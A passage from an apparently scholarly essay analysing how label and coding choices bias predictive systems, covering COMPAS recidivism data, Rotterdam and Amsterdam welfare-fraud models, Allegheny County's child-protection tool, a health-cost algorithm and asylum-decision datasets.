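Other choices in the same file are value judgments that checking the data cannot settle. Someone who mainly fears violence could count only violent offences, which lowers the share of recidivists from 45% to about 11% in ProPublica's files, both of which have the faulty cut-off. Someone setting bail might want to count missed hearings, which ProPublica reasonably left out because COMPAS has a separate score for them. Whether to treat a medium score as "higher risk" depends on how bad one thinks a false alarm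 is, a question of inductive risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the ratio rose from about 2:1 to 3:1.

ProPublica's two-year file omits the last 756 people on its list of pretrial defendants, although ProPublica could have followed many of them for two years. Barenstein found no explanation for the omission. It looks like a mistake, but without a record of why these people were left out, nobody can rule out a deliberate choice.

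### The case for rearrest and the replies to it

Rearrest has practical advantages over other measures of recidivism. Police record arrests, while most undetected crimes leave no trace in a person's file. Arrest records are available sooner than convictions, and agencies across the country keep them, so researchers can apply one definition to people released in different states. Slow progress towards a federal measure of reconviction suggests that these advantages are real.

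Comparability is the weakest of them. Fogliato and colleagues found that arrest rates differ widely between places, so the same definition of recidivism can capture half of the offenders in one county and a quarter in another.

Counting convictions instead of arrests would exclude many mistaken arrests, but it adds another factor to the formula without removing the earlier one. If courts convict 60% of the people arrested in each district, Ash's chance of reconviction is 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%, still twice Birch's 4.5%. The National Institute of Justice says only that a conviction measure could reduce "some portion" of the racial differences in PATTERN's predictions.

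Critics of fairness rules argue that adjusting a tool to treat racial groups more equally makes it less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that these critics measure accuracy against rearrest. If rearrest data exaggerate one group's risk, a model that matches them less closely may look less accurate but predict crime better. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai analyze the COMPAS data and conclude that the data contain racial bias, that common models make it worse, and that fairness rules need not make predictions of crime less accurate.

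Their point about the measure of accuracy is sound. If Ash and Birch are equally likely to reoffend, a rule that gives them equal scores will predict rearrest less well and reoffending better. This does not show that a fairness rule improves predictions of crime in Broward County. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. Neither they nor their opponents can therefore measure the accuracy they are arguing about. If arrest records understate assaults by Black offenders, as the figures from the 16 states suggest, a rule that lowered Black defendants' scores could make predictions of assault worse.

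They also describe ProPublica's file as COMPAS's training data. Barenstein notes that the data Northpointe used to build the tool are not public, so an analysis of ProPublica's file cannot show how much bias COMPAS added to the records it learned from.

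## Audits of welfare, child-protection and health systems

The data that Northpointe used to build COMPAS are not public, but outsiders have had more access to the data behind four other systems. Two picked people for welfare investigations in Dutch cities, one helps an American county decide which reports of child neglect to follow up, and one chose patients for extra medical care. All four scored real people, so a badly chosen label or coding rule could send an investigator to someone's home or keep a sick person out of the care programme.

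### Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people, and from 2017 it used a model to help decide which of them to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1 based on 315 columns of data, and each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to a benefit cut or a large demand for repayment.

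Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model, the code that built it and the training data, but not the labels. The data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story Lighthouse produced with WIRED. Each person had the label "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included any breach of the rules, deliberate or not. Ms Doyle, who reported her new hours seven weeks late, would have had the same label as someone who hid a second job for years.

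People on welfare must report changes in their household or finances. The city said it used such a broad label to discover unreported changes quickly, before someone had received too much or too little for a long time. For that purpose, an honest mistake matters as much as a lie. But the label is a poor basis for deciding whose home to search for evidence of fraud. The city said that many breaches occur because recipients must report even small changes immediately, through a process that many of them do not understand. A model trained on those breaches may therefore learn to identify people who struggle with forms.

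The people in the training data had come to the city's attention through random checks, through anonymous tips, or because they belonged to a category the city was investigating that year, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of them had a "yes" label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients.

Mixing these sources can create a pattern that does not exist among recipients. Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, and that random checks find a breach in 21% of cases and tips in 60%. If 80 of the 100 men in the data came from random checks and 20 from tips, about 29 of them have a "yes" label. If 20 of the 100 women came from random checks and 80 from tips, about 52 of them do. A model trained on these records would rate women as nearly twice as likely to break the rules, although every label is correct. Lighthouse Reports considers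 such distortions very likely in Rotterdam. The city would not say in detail how it had selected people, so nobody outside can tell which groups were affected.

The table included only 52 people under 27. About 7% of recipients were that young, so a representative table would have included about 880. Age was by far the most important column in the model, and younger people received higher scores. Even a random sample of 52 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and this sample was probably not random. But the small number of young people cannot explain the whole effect of age, because scores also fell steadily with age among older recipients, who made up nearly all of the data.

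Caseworkers' impressions supplied 54 of the 315 columns, including some about people's appearance. In the field for general observations, any comment was coded as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that a model would use their notes.

Another column used numerical codes for 265 languages. About half the people had the code 0, which the city admitted it could not explain. These people were over-represented among the highest scores. If 0 only meant that nobody had filled in the field, a person's chance of being investigated depended partly on whether a clerk had done so.

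The reporters tested for disparities in two ways. In the simple test, they compared the scores of actual people in the data. In the controlled test, they made two copies of the data that differed in one respect. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Like the city, they treated the top 10% of scores as high-risk.

| People compared | Test | How many times more likely to be flagged |
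|---|---|---|
| Had not passed the Dutch language requirement, against those who had | Simple | Almost 2 |
| The same | Controlled | More than 1.5 |
| Weak in Dutch on every language column, against strong | Controlled | 2.2 |
| Parents, against people without children | Simple | A little over 2 |
| In financial difficulty, against not | Simple | More than 2 |
| Women, against men | Controlled | 1.25 |
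| Migrant mothers, against single Dutch men | Controlled | More than 5 |

Parenthood itself accounted for only a small part of the gap between parents and others. When the reporters changed only parenthood, parents with one child were over-represented among high scores by a factor of 1.09, compared with 1.7 for parents in the simple test. The rest of the gap came from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

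These figures do not show that the model was wrong about any of these groups. If parents did break the rules more often, an accurate model would flag more of them. The reporters could not test this because the city withheld the labels on privacy grounds. They needed the labels to compare the error rates for men and women, and to check whether men and women with the same score had broken the rules equally often. They also needed to know which labels came from the random checks, since the others partly reflect whom the city had chosen to investigate.

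The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find 21 breaches per hundred people, checks guided by the model would find about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated without a breach being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom the reporters consulted, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure supports.

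According to the Pulitzer Center's account of the investigation, Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that using low literacy as a proxy could lead to biased results and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations. It later accepted the reporters' general findings too, and said that it had changed the model's columns four times before giving up on the model.

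By then the city had stopped using the model. The Municipality of Rotterdam's official register entry, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the model's end date. The city told the reporters that it was developing a replacement but would not describe it. The audit office has since reviewed the city's algorithms again, and Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* describes the second report, *Kleur Bekennen*, as considerably milder than the first.

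### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam knew about the earlier Dutch scandals when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would screen new welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, a task caseworkers already did. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 columns of data, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also listed the project in the government's public register of algorithms.

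The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation worthy", and Amsterdam admitted that people could interpret it differently. For example, two investigators could agree that a form contains an unexplained deposit of €300 but disagree about whether that justifies asking for a year of bank statements. As with Ms Doyle's label, their answers depend partly on how bad they think it is to trouble an honest person.

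More than half of the training cases had the "worthy" label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The two figures measure different things, because the training cases covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. But a model trained on those cases will greatly overestimate how common problems are among ordinary applicants.

The city then had to decide what it meant by fair treatment. Lighthouse Reports, which examined this model as well, compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original version:

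| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants fare worse on the measure in the second row and better on the other three. The city chose to equalise the measure in the third row, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the second-row measure as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

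Equalising either the third or the fourth row does not equalise the other, although they seem similar. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the groups would have been equal on the city's measure, but an applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch (15/53) and a 37% chance if not (15/40). Someone could reasonably prefer the fourth row for that reason.

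In tests on applications from 2021 and 2022, the original model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women. The city responded by reweighting the training data.

An invented set of 100 past cases shows how reweighting works. Half the people have a Western nationality and half a non-Western one. The label "worthy" is attached to 20 of the 50 Western cases and 30 of the 50 non-Western cases. If it were equally common in both groups, each would have 25 "worthy" cases. The team therefore counts each "worthy" Western case as 25/20, or 1.25 cases, and each "worthy" non-Western case as 25/30, or 0.83. It counts each of the other 30 Western cases as 0.83 and each of the other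 20 non-Western cases as 1.25. Both groups now contain the equivalent of 25 "worthy" cases and 25 others. The labels are unchanged, but treating columns that merely indicate nationality as signs of a doubtful application no longer improves the model's predictions on the reweighted data.

This makes sense if the original difference came from harsher investigations of non-Western applicants. If their applications did contain more errors, perhaps because the forms are harder in a second language, reweighting makes the training data less accurate in order to spread wrongful investigations more evenly. A city could defend that too, but on different grounds.

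Reweighting nearly eliminated the gap by nationality on the test data. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes.

Between June and August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people. It also led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that warranted investigation.

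The excess of investigations can be explained by the different mix of cases in the training data and among real applicants. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. In training data where half the cases are "worthy", that score means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applicants are worth investigating, the starting odds are 7/93, or 0.075 to 1, instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, so an applicant at the cut-off would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. For that chance to be 56%, the cut-off would have had to be about 0.94. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that caseworkers' 7% was the true share and that only the mix of cases had changed. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

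Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so chance may account for some of it. The new bias was also in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias, but there is no evidence to explain why.

The city's social affairs official stopped the pilot in November 2023. (Lighthouse Reports' overview page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, gives the date as autumn 2024, apparently by mistake.) Project staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch people. It promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several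 times by June 2025.

### Which of the failures better data could have cured

Some of Rotterdam's problems count as mistakes under the test proposed earlier. Someone should have found out what the language code 0 meant or removed the column, and nobody who wants to know a caseworker's opinion would code praise and criticism as the same number. Keeping the text of the comments, or at least recording whether they were favourable, would have fixed the second problem, but it would not have settled whether a caseworker's opinion of someone's hairstyle should affect a fraud score at all.

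Both cities could also have used a training set that looked more like the population. With enough random checks, Rotterdam's would have included 880 young people and a realistic share of breaches. But investigations are intrusive. If the city had chosen all 12,707 people at random, about 10,000 of them would have been investigated without having broken any rule, compared with about 6,350 in the actual data. Someone has to decide whether a fairer model justifies those additional investigations. A smaller random sample, or reweighting by how each person entered the data, would impose less on claimants but leave the estimates less certain.

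The labels are harder to fix. Amsterdam could have asked several investigators to judge each file, which would have shown how often they disagreed, but it would still have had to decide how much suspicion makes a file "worthy". To separate mistakes from deceit, Rotterdam would first have had to decide what counted as deceit, as the benefits agency had to do with Ms Doyle.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, raised an objection that better data could not have answered. Its feedback persuaded the city to use fewer columns and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. De Zwart suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The city could have used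 much of the same technology to predict this different outcome.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a predictive tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool doesn't affect those cases. It estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20.

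Gerchick and colleagues (2023) audited a 2021 version of the model in *The Devil is in the Details*, a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The county gave the team training records for referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of scores from actual use.

Like the Danish team that predicted placements outside the home, the tool's developers chose an outcome that the authorities decide. A removal reflects what happened to the child, but also what an investigator noticed and what a court was willing to order. As with jailed defendants, the label is indeterminate for children whose calls the screeners dismissed, and the county trained the model on children it had investigated. There is also a risk of a feedback loop, because a high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead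 to a removal, and that removal may appear in later training data as confirmation of the score.

The county wanted to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". The data held about 800 variables, including records from jails, juvenile probation and public mental health services. The developers used a threshold to decide which variables to keep, and described their choice of threshold for the first version as "rather arbitrary" and based on trial and error.

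Several inputs recorded whether anyone in the household had ever been in a particular system. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail would be marked indefinitely, even without a conviction. The jail marker applied to 65% of referrals involving a Black household and 40% of other referrals. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%. The mental health records came only from public services, so a parent who paid for a private therapist would look the same in this data as one who had never needed therapy. Among people whose other data were identical, those linked to an alleged perpetrator with a mental health record scored up to three points higher.

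The auditors retrained the model without some of these inputs. The developers' main measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give 0.5. The full model's AUC was 0.739. Dropping the juvenile probation data lowered it only to 0.737, and dropping the "ever-in" columns had the same effect, so keeping these inputs for the sake of accuracy is hard to justify.

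Removing the "ever-in" columns also did little to narrow racial gaps. Among referrals with five or more people, the full model recommended an investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a difference of 17.4 percentage points. Without the columns, the difference was still 15.6 points. A county that objects to holding people's pasts against them has a good reason to drop these columns, but doing so is unlikely to remove most of the disparity.

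The developers made another set of choices after training. Each score from 1 to 20 represents 5% of the children in the test data, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for predicted risk of removal. Fewer than half of the children with that score were later removed. The tool also assigns each household the highest score of any child in it. If three children score 5, 10 and 18, the whole family counts as high-risk, even if the report concerns the child who scored 5. The screener must then send an investigator unless a supervisor approves an exception.

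This rule is more likely to label large families high-risk. The top 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of being labelled high-risk and a family with three would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share much of their data, so the real increase is smaller. In the county's records, the rule would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of others. Household size did not explain the whole gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than others of the same size.

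Using the highest score is defensible, since one child in serious danger is reason enough to visit. But the developers mostly reported how well the tool predicted outcomes for individual children. When the ACLU tested the household scores, which determine what screeners see, it found weaker performance or larger racial gaps by several measures.

The county had not responded to the ACLU's requests for comment by the time the audit appeared, but its general position was already public. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with two ethicists it had consulted that the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, and that not using it would therefore raise ethical problems of its own.

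A study of almost 80,000 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019 supports part of that defence (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The study is not independent, because Vaithianathan is one of the tool's designers (MuckRock, *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*). Before the county introduced the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation when a referral involved a Black child than a White child. The tool reduced this gap by about 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

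To check that the change in removals did not come from some other reform, Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared neglect referrals with abuse referrals, which the county investigated regardless of the score, and got similar results. They add that investigators never see the score, which weakens the feedback loop but does not eliminate it, since the score still influences whom they visit.

The ACLU compared the tool with other ways of building it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared it with screeners working without it. A tool can narrow the gap left by human judgment and still produce a wider gap than a slightly different tool would. The later study also reports fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and White children, but it defines these errors by whether a removal followed, so the error rates are convincing only if removal is a good proxy for danger.

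MuckRock reports that an earlier, less favourable evaluation by two Stanford researchers found greater accuracy for White children but no noticeable improvement in the screeners' consistency.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

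The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on other patients who are equally ill. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of treatment in a year. One receives $9,000 of it, while the other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and receives $6,000. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will admit only the first patient, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

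Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study that uses the same example, notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional check of whether cost was a reliable measure.

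Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel write in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that Obermeyer and colleagues showed that changing the label to a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity. The 46.5% figure, however, describes the effect of removing the disparity altogether, not of switching to any particular label.

A better label can still be biased. The later study compares total costs with two other labels, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The count of conditions seems closest to need, but it depends on diagnoses. If the patient who misses appointments has an illness that no doctor has recorded, the count also understates that patient's need, though probably by less than total costs do.

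The choice between the alternatives also depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients would prefer the count of conditions, while one that wants to prevent expensive emergencies might prefer avoidable costs. Neither choice would be a factual mistake. Treating total cost as a measure of need is a mistake if equally ill people are known to receive unequal care, and better health data can largely correct it.

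The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers warned against assuming the same results elsewhere. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

### What the auditors could see

The four audits differ most in what the auditors could compare the label with.

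| System | What the label recorded | What it left unsettled | What the auditors could compare scores with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Any breach of welfare rules | Whether the person meant to deceive | No outcomes, because the city withheld the labels |
| Amsterdam | An application "worthy" of investigation | How much suspicion is enough | The judgments of the city's investigators |
| Allegheny County | Removal from home within two years | Whether the child was in danger | Removals, which the authorities decide |
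| Health algorithm | Cost of care | How ill the patient was | Separate signs of illness |

An auditor who has only the model can find out which people get high scores and which columns produce those scores. With the labels as well, the auditor can calculate error rates, but only for predicting the label. Only the health researchers could check scores against something close to the construct itself, and so show that the label was biased and in which direction. The other auditors could explain why a label was doubtful but could not measure how far off it was.

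Even limited access took a long time. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to release its model. The city sent the reporters a web page with a chart for each column of the training data, and they found the underlying rows, included by accident, in the page's source code. The city later asked them to delete the data. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), six years passed between the model's introduction and the first full public account of it.

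Amsterdam cooperated from the start, but European data protection law prevented it from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters wrote their own tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests that other public bodies could copy this arrangement, which protects applicants' privacy. But the auditors must trust the organisation they are auditing. The reporters saw no sign that Amsterdam had altered any figures, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some results differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding.

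Allegheny County supplied individual records with the names removed, which allowed the auditors to retrain the model and measure what each group of columns contributed. Nobody did this for Rotterdam, where controlled tests could show how the finished model reacted to a change in a person's file but not how it would have scored people if the city had prepared the data differently. The Allegheny records were close to the training data for the version the auditors studied, but the county had adopted a newer version by the time the audit was published. The auditors could only say that several of the same design choices still seemed to be in place.

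## Asylum decisions turned into datasets

The researchers who audited the health algorithm could compare its scores with separate signs of illness. No similar check exists for asylum decisions, because the recorded outcome is an official's judgment and no later event shows whether that judgment was right. Researchers have still trained models on large collections of asylum decisions from Denmark, the United States and Canada, but they did so to study how officials decide rather than to decide claims.

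### Why nobody can check the label

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country with a "well-founded fear" of persecution there for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group (quoted in Nielsen, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2021, *Confronting Asylum Decision-making through Prototyping Sensemaking of Data and Participation*). The Convention does not say how states should establish this. Officials often have little evidence except the applicant's own account, so they have to decide whether they believe it and whether the facts they believe amount to a risk. *Risk and Credibility*, a guide to the process by the Danish site refugees.dk, treats errors about credibility as inevitable and adds that the people who receive asylum are not always the "right" ones.

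In bail cases, the labels are indeterminate only for jailed defendants, since the court learns whether the people it released returned to court. In asylum cases, the label is indeterminate whichever way the authority decides. If it grants asylum, the applicant stays and nobody learns what would have happened at home. If it refuses, the file ends with the refusal. Even following people after their return would not settle the question, because someone with a well-founded fear can escape harm by hiding for years.

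A model trained on such files learns to predict decisions. Suppose that 40 of 100 people who appeal are refugees. The appeal board recognises 24 of them and refuses 16, and it also grants asylum to 6 of the other 60. A model that copies every decision scores 100% in testing, although it rejects 16 refugees. A model that identified every refugee correctly would score only 78%, because it would agree with the board on 24 grants and 54 refusals.

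The label also depends on where the person applies. In 2018 Somali applicants had an 8% chance of asylum at the first decision in Denmark, 34% in Norway and 48% in Sweden, according to the University of Copenhagen's *How asylum seeker credibility is assessed by authorities*. Any differences between the applicants were probably too small to explain the sixfold gap between Denmark and Sweden.

### Credibility at the Danish appeals board

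The Danish Immigration Service makes the first decision on an asylum claim. If it refuses, the case goes automatically to the Refugee Appeals Board, whose decision is final. *Encoding Care in Casework* (Nielsen, 2023) includes a study, conducted with Naja Holten Møller, of 50 randomly chosen summaries of the Board's decisions from 2017 to 2020. The Board upheld the refusal in 44 of these cases and granted asylum in six.

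In the refusals, the Board relied on discrepancies in the data about the applicant. It compared the application form with the official's written version of the interview, and what the applicant told the Immigration Service with what the Board heard later. It also used other countries' records, background reports on the applicant's country, and data from phones or social media, which came up in three of the 50 cases. One man had told the Swedish authorities that the Taliban held him for two years, and the Danish authorities that it was about three. Another wrote on his form that his parents were killed in 2004 but said 2002 in his interview.

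The Board sometimes counted an omission as a discrepancy. It thought one woman had invented her conflict with the Syrian authorities, partly because she had not mentioned it on her form. Filling in the form is voluntary, and an applicant who leaves it blank cannot contradict it later. Interviews can last eight hours. An interpreter translates, then reads the official's summary back at the end so that the applicant can correct it.

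Contradictions in an asylum seeker's account can come from a false story, a bad memory or a poor translation. How much doubt to tolerate is a question of inductive risk, and a dataset row marked "refused" does not show how much the official tolerated.

Nielsen and Møller read the Board's own justifications, and their sample contains only six grants. The sample therefore cannot show how often the Board notices a discrepancy and believes the applicant anyway.

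### Coding 8,000 appeal summaries

Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications*, used the same public database. They wrote programs that searched the Danish text of all of the roughly 8,000 summaries from 2003 to 2020 for telling words and phrases. Two Danish members of the team, one of them a legal expert, read 50 cases to choose the features and check the programs. The programs matched the readers in every case on country of origin, dates and type of claim, in 96% of cases on gender, and in at least 83% on every other feature.

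Several of their coding rules remove information that the law would treat as relevant:

| Coding rule | What the law would consider | What the code erases |
|---|---|---|
| The program assigns a whole family to a male applicant | Each person's own risk, including persecution of women | The wife's claim, which may be the stronger one |
| A case counts as "granted" if only an accompanying child receives asylum | The parent's risk and the child's risk separately | The parent's refusal |
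| Atheists, agnostics and non-believers become "Non-religious" | How dangerous that person's views are at home | The difference between open denial and private doubt |
| Rare religions become "Others" | Persecution of that particular faith | Which faith it is |
| Political involvement is yes or no | The person's opinions and role, and who holds power | The organisation and what the person did in it |
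| "Not detected" counts as "no" | Whether the person really was uninvolved | The difference between no involvement and no mention of it |
| "Unknown homeland" is a country of origin | The country in which the person would face the risk | Why the country is unknown |

The first rule is a mistake under the test proposed earlier, and Katsikouli and colleagues list it as an extraction error. The second is harder to classify, because "granted" is the right entry for someone who wants to know whether the Board changed any part of the first decision, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know whether the adult received protection. Giving each family member a separate row would serve both purposes. Currently, the two rules together could cause a family in which only the daughter receives asylum to be recorded as a man who received it.

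The team put a religion from its reference list under "Others" if it appeared only once in the dataset, and gave a word not on the list its own category only if it appeared more than ten times. This makes sense statistically, because nobody can estimate a success rate from one case. But a religion may be rare in the files because few of its members managed to leave their country. If the Board treated those members unfairly, the table would not show it. Bowker and Star describe this problem with unrecorded categories.

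The programs had found the names of applicants' political organisations, but the team chose to use only a yes or no for political involvement "for the time being". Applicants with no detected involvement won their appeals slightly more often, which seems odd because political opinion is one of the Convention's grounds for protection. One possible reason is that "yes" covers both persecuted dissidents and members of armed movements, whose involvement may count against their claims.

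The marital status column has a separate category for cases where the text does not mention it, but the columns for political involvement, military involvement and earlier asylum applications do not. An omission from a summary is poor evidence that something did not happen, because whoever writes the summary presumably includes what mattered to the decision and leaves out much of the rest.

The most surprising column records whether the text mentions discrepancies in the applicant's case. In the full dataset, the program found discrepancies in nearly 40% of cases, and the Board granted asylum almost as often in those cases as in the rest, even though discrepancies were central to the refusals that Nielsen and Møller read. The program may have missed some phrasings, and the column records a contradiction about torture the same way as one about a travel date. This column also comes from the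 Board's written reasons, so nobody could fill it in reliably before the decision.

No applicant with an unknown homeland won an appeal. Katsikouli and colleagues say these people did not want to reveal their country, while Nielsen and colleagues see a system built around nation states that disadvantages people who do not fit it. Both explanations could be right, and some of these applicants may have named a country and not been believed. A model trained on the table would predict an almost certain refusal for all of them.

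### How predictable the appeals were

Katsikouli and colleagues trained six types of model on every combination of 13 features, about 8,000 for each type. They used both the complete dataset and a balanced sample with equal numbers of grants and refusals.

| Type of model | Accuracy, complete dataset | Accuracy, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83–92% | 44–78% |
| Random forest | Up to 85% | Up to 82% |
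| Neural network | Up to 77% | Up to 69% |
| Naive Bayes | About 78% | 44–62% |
| Logistic regression | Similar to naive Bayes | Similar to naive Bayes |
| Support vector machine | 22–78% | 42–61% |

The 78% that recurs in the first column is less impressive than it looks. The support vector machine's lowest and highest results, 22% and 78%, add up to 100%, as one would expect if some of those models predicted refusal for nearly everyone, others predicted acceptance for nearly everyone, and the Board had refused about 78% of the appeals. The researchers also concluded that their naive Bayes models' predictions were mostly guesses. On the balanced sample, where guessing gives 50%, the best model reached 82% and many were little better than chance.

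Another coding choice may explain part of the gap between model types. The team gave each country, religion and ethnicity a number. Logistic regression multiplies that number by a single weight, so if Libya were 1, Eritrea 2 and Morocco 3, it would have to place Eritreans exactly halfway between Libyans and Moroccans, all else being equal. In the data, Eritreans won about half their appeals, while Libyans and Moroccans won none. Decision trees and random forests can split the numbers several times and isolate Eritrea. Nationality is not a quantity, whatever one's view of asylum, and giving each country its own yes-or-no column would avoid the problem.

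Katsikouli and colleagues call the predictability of the appeals "worrisome", but they warn against treating it as proof of bias. Religion, the type of claim and the date of entry were the strongest predictors. The Convention names religion and nationality, and conditions in a country change over time, so even a fair board's decisions would be partly predictable from these columns.

A label may also depend on when the Board heard the case. The Board granted noticeably more appeals in 2013 than in the years around it. New members joined that year, but the rate fell again in 2014 without a similar change in membership. Katsikouli and colleagues think it more likely that the Board reinterpreted the law for certain kinds of case and that the Immigration Service then adopted the new reading. If so, two people with the same story could have opposite labels because the Board heard one of them a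 year earlier.

The dataset also omits everyone who received asylum at the first decision. Suppose 100 people arrive from one country, the Immigration Service accepts 80 of them, and 2 of the other 20 win on appeal. Overall, 82% receive asylum, but the success rate in the appeal data is 10%. A model trained on appeals would rate people from that country as poor candidates for asylum, because the strong claims never reached the Board.

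### Differences between judges

The best argument for building such datasets is that they can expose arbitrary decisions without anyone knowing which applicants are really refugees. If a court assigns cases at random, and one judge grants 10% of claims while another grants 60%, differences between their cases cannot explain the gap. On average, at least half of the applicants would have had a different result before the other judge. The outcome therefore depends heavily on luck, though the figures do not show which judge is closer to the truth.

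Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, examined 492,903 American asylum hearings before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. They describe the assignment of judges as random. For each year, they trained a random forest on past cases and tested it on the next twelve months. By 2013, it predicted about 82% of outcomes correctly, compared with about 75% for predicting a denial in every case.

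Trends, mainly how often the judge had granted asylum in other cases, had 49% of the model's weight, and information about the case itself had 20%. Some trend columns used information from the future, because a judge's average included later decisions. Without those columns, the model averaged 79% over the whole period, and the trends still had 27% of the weight.

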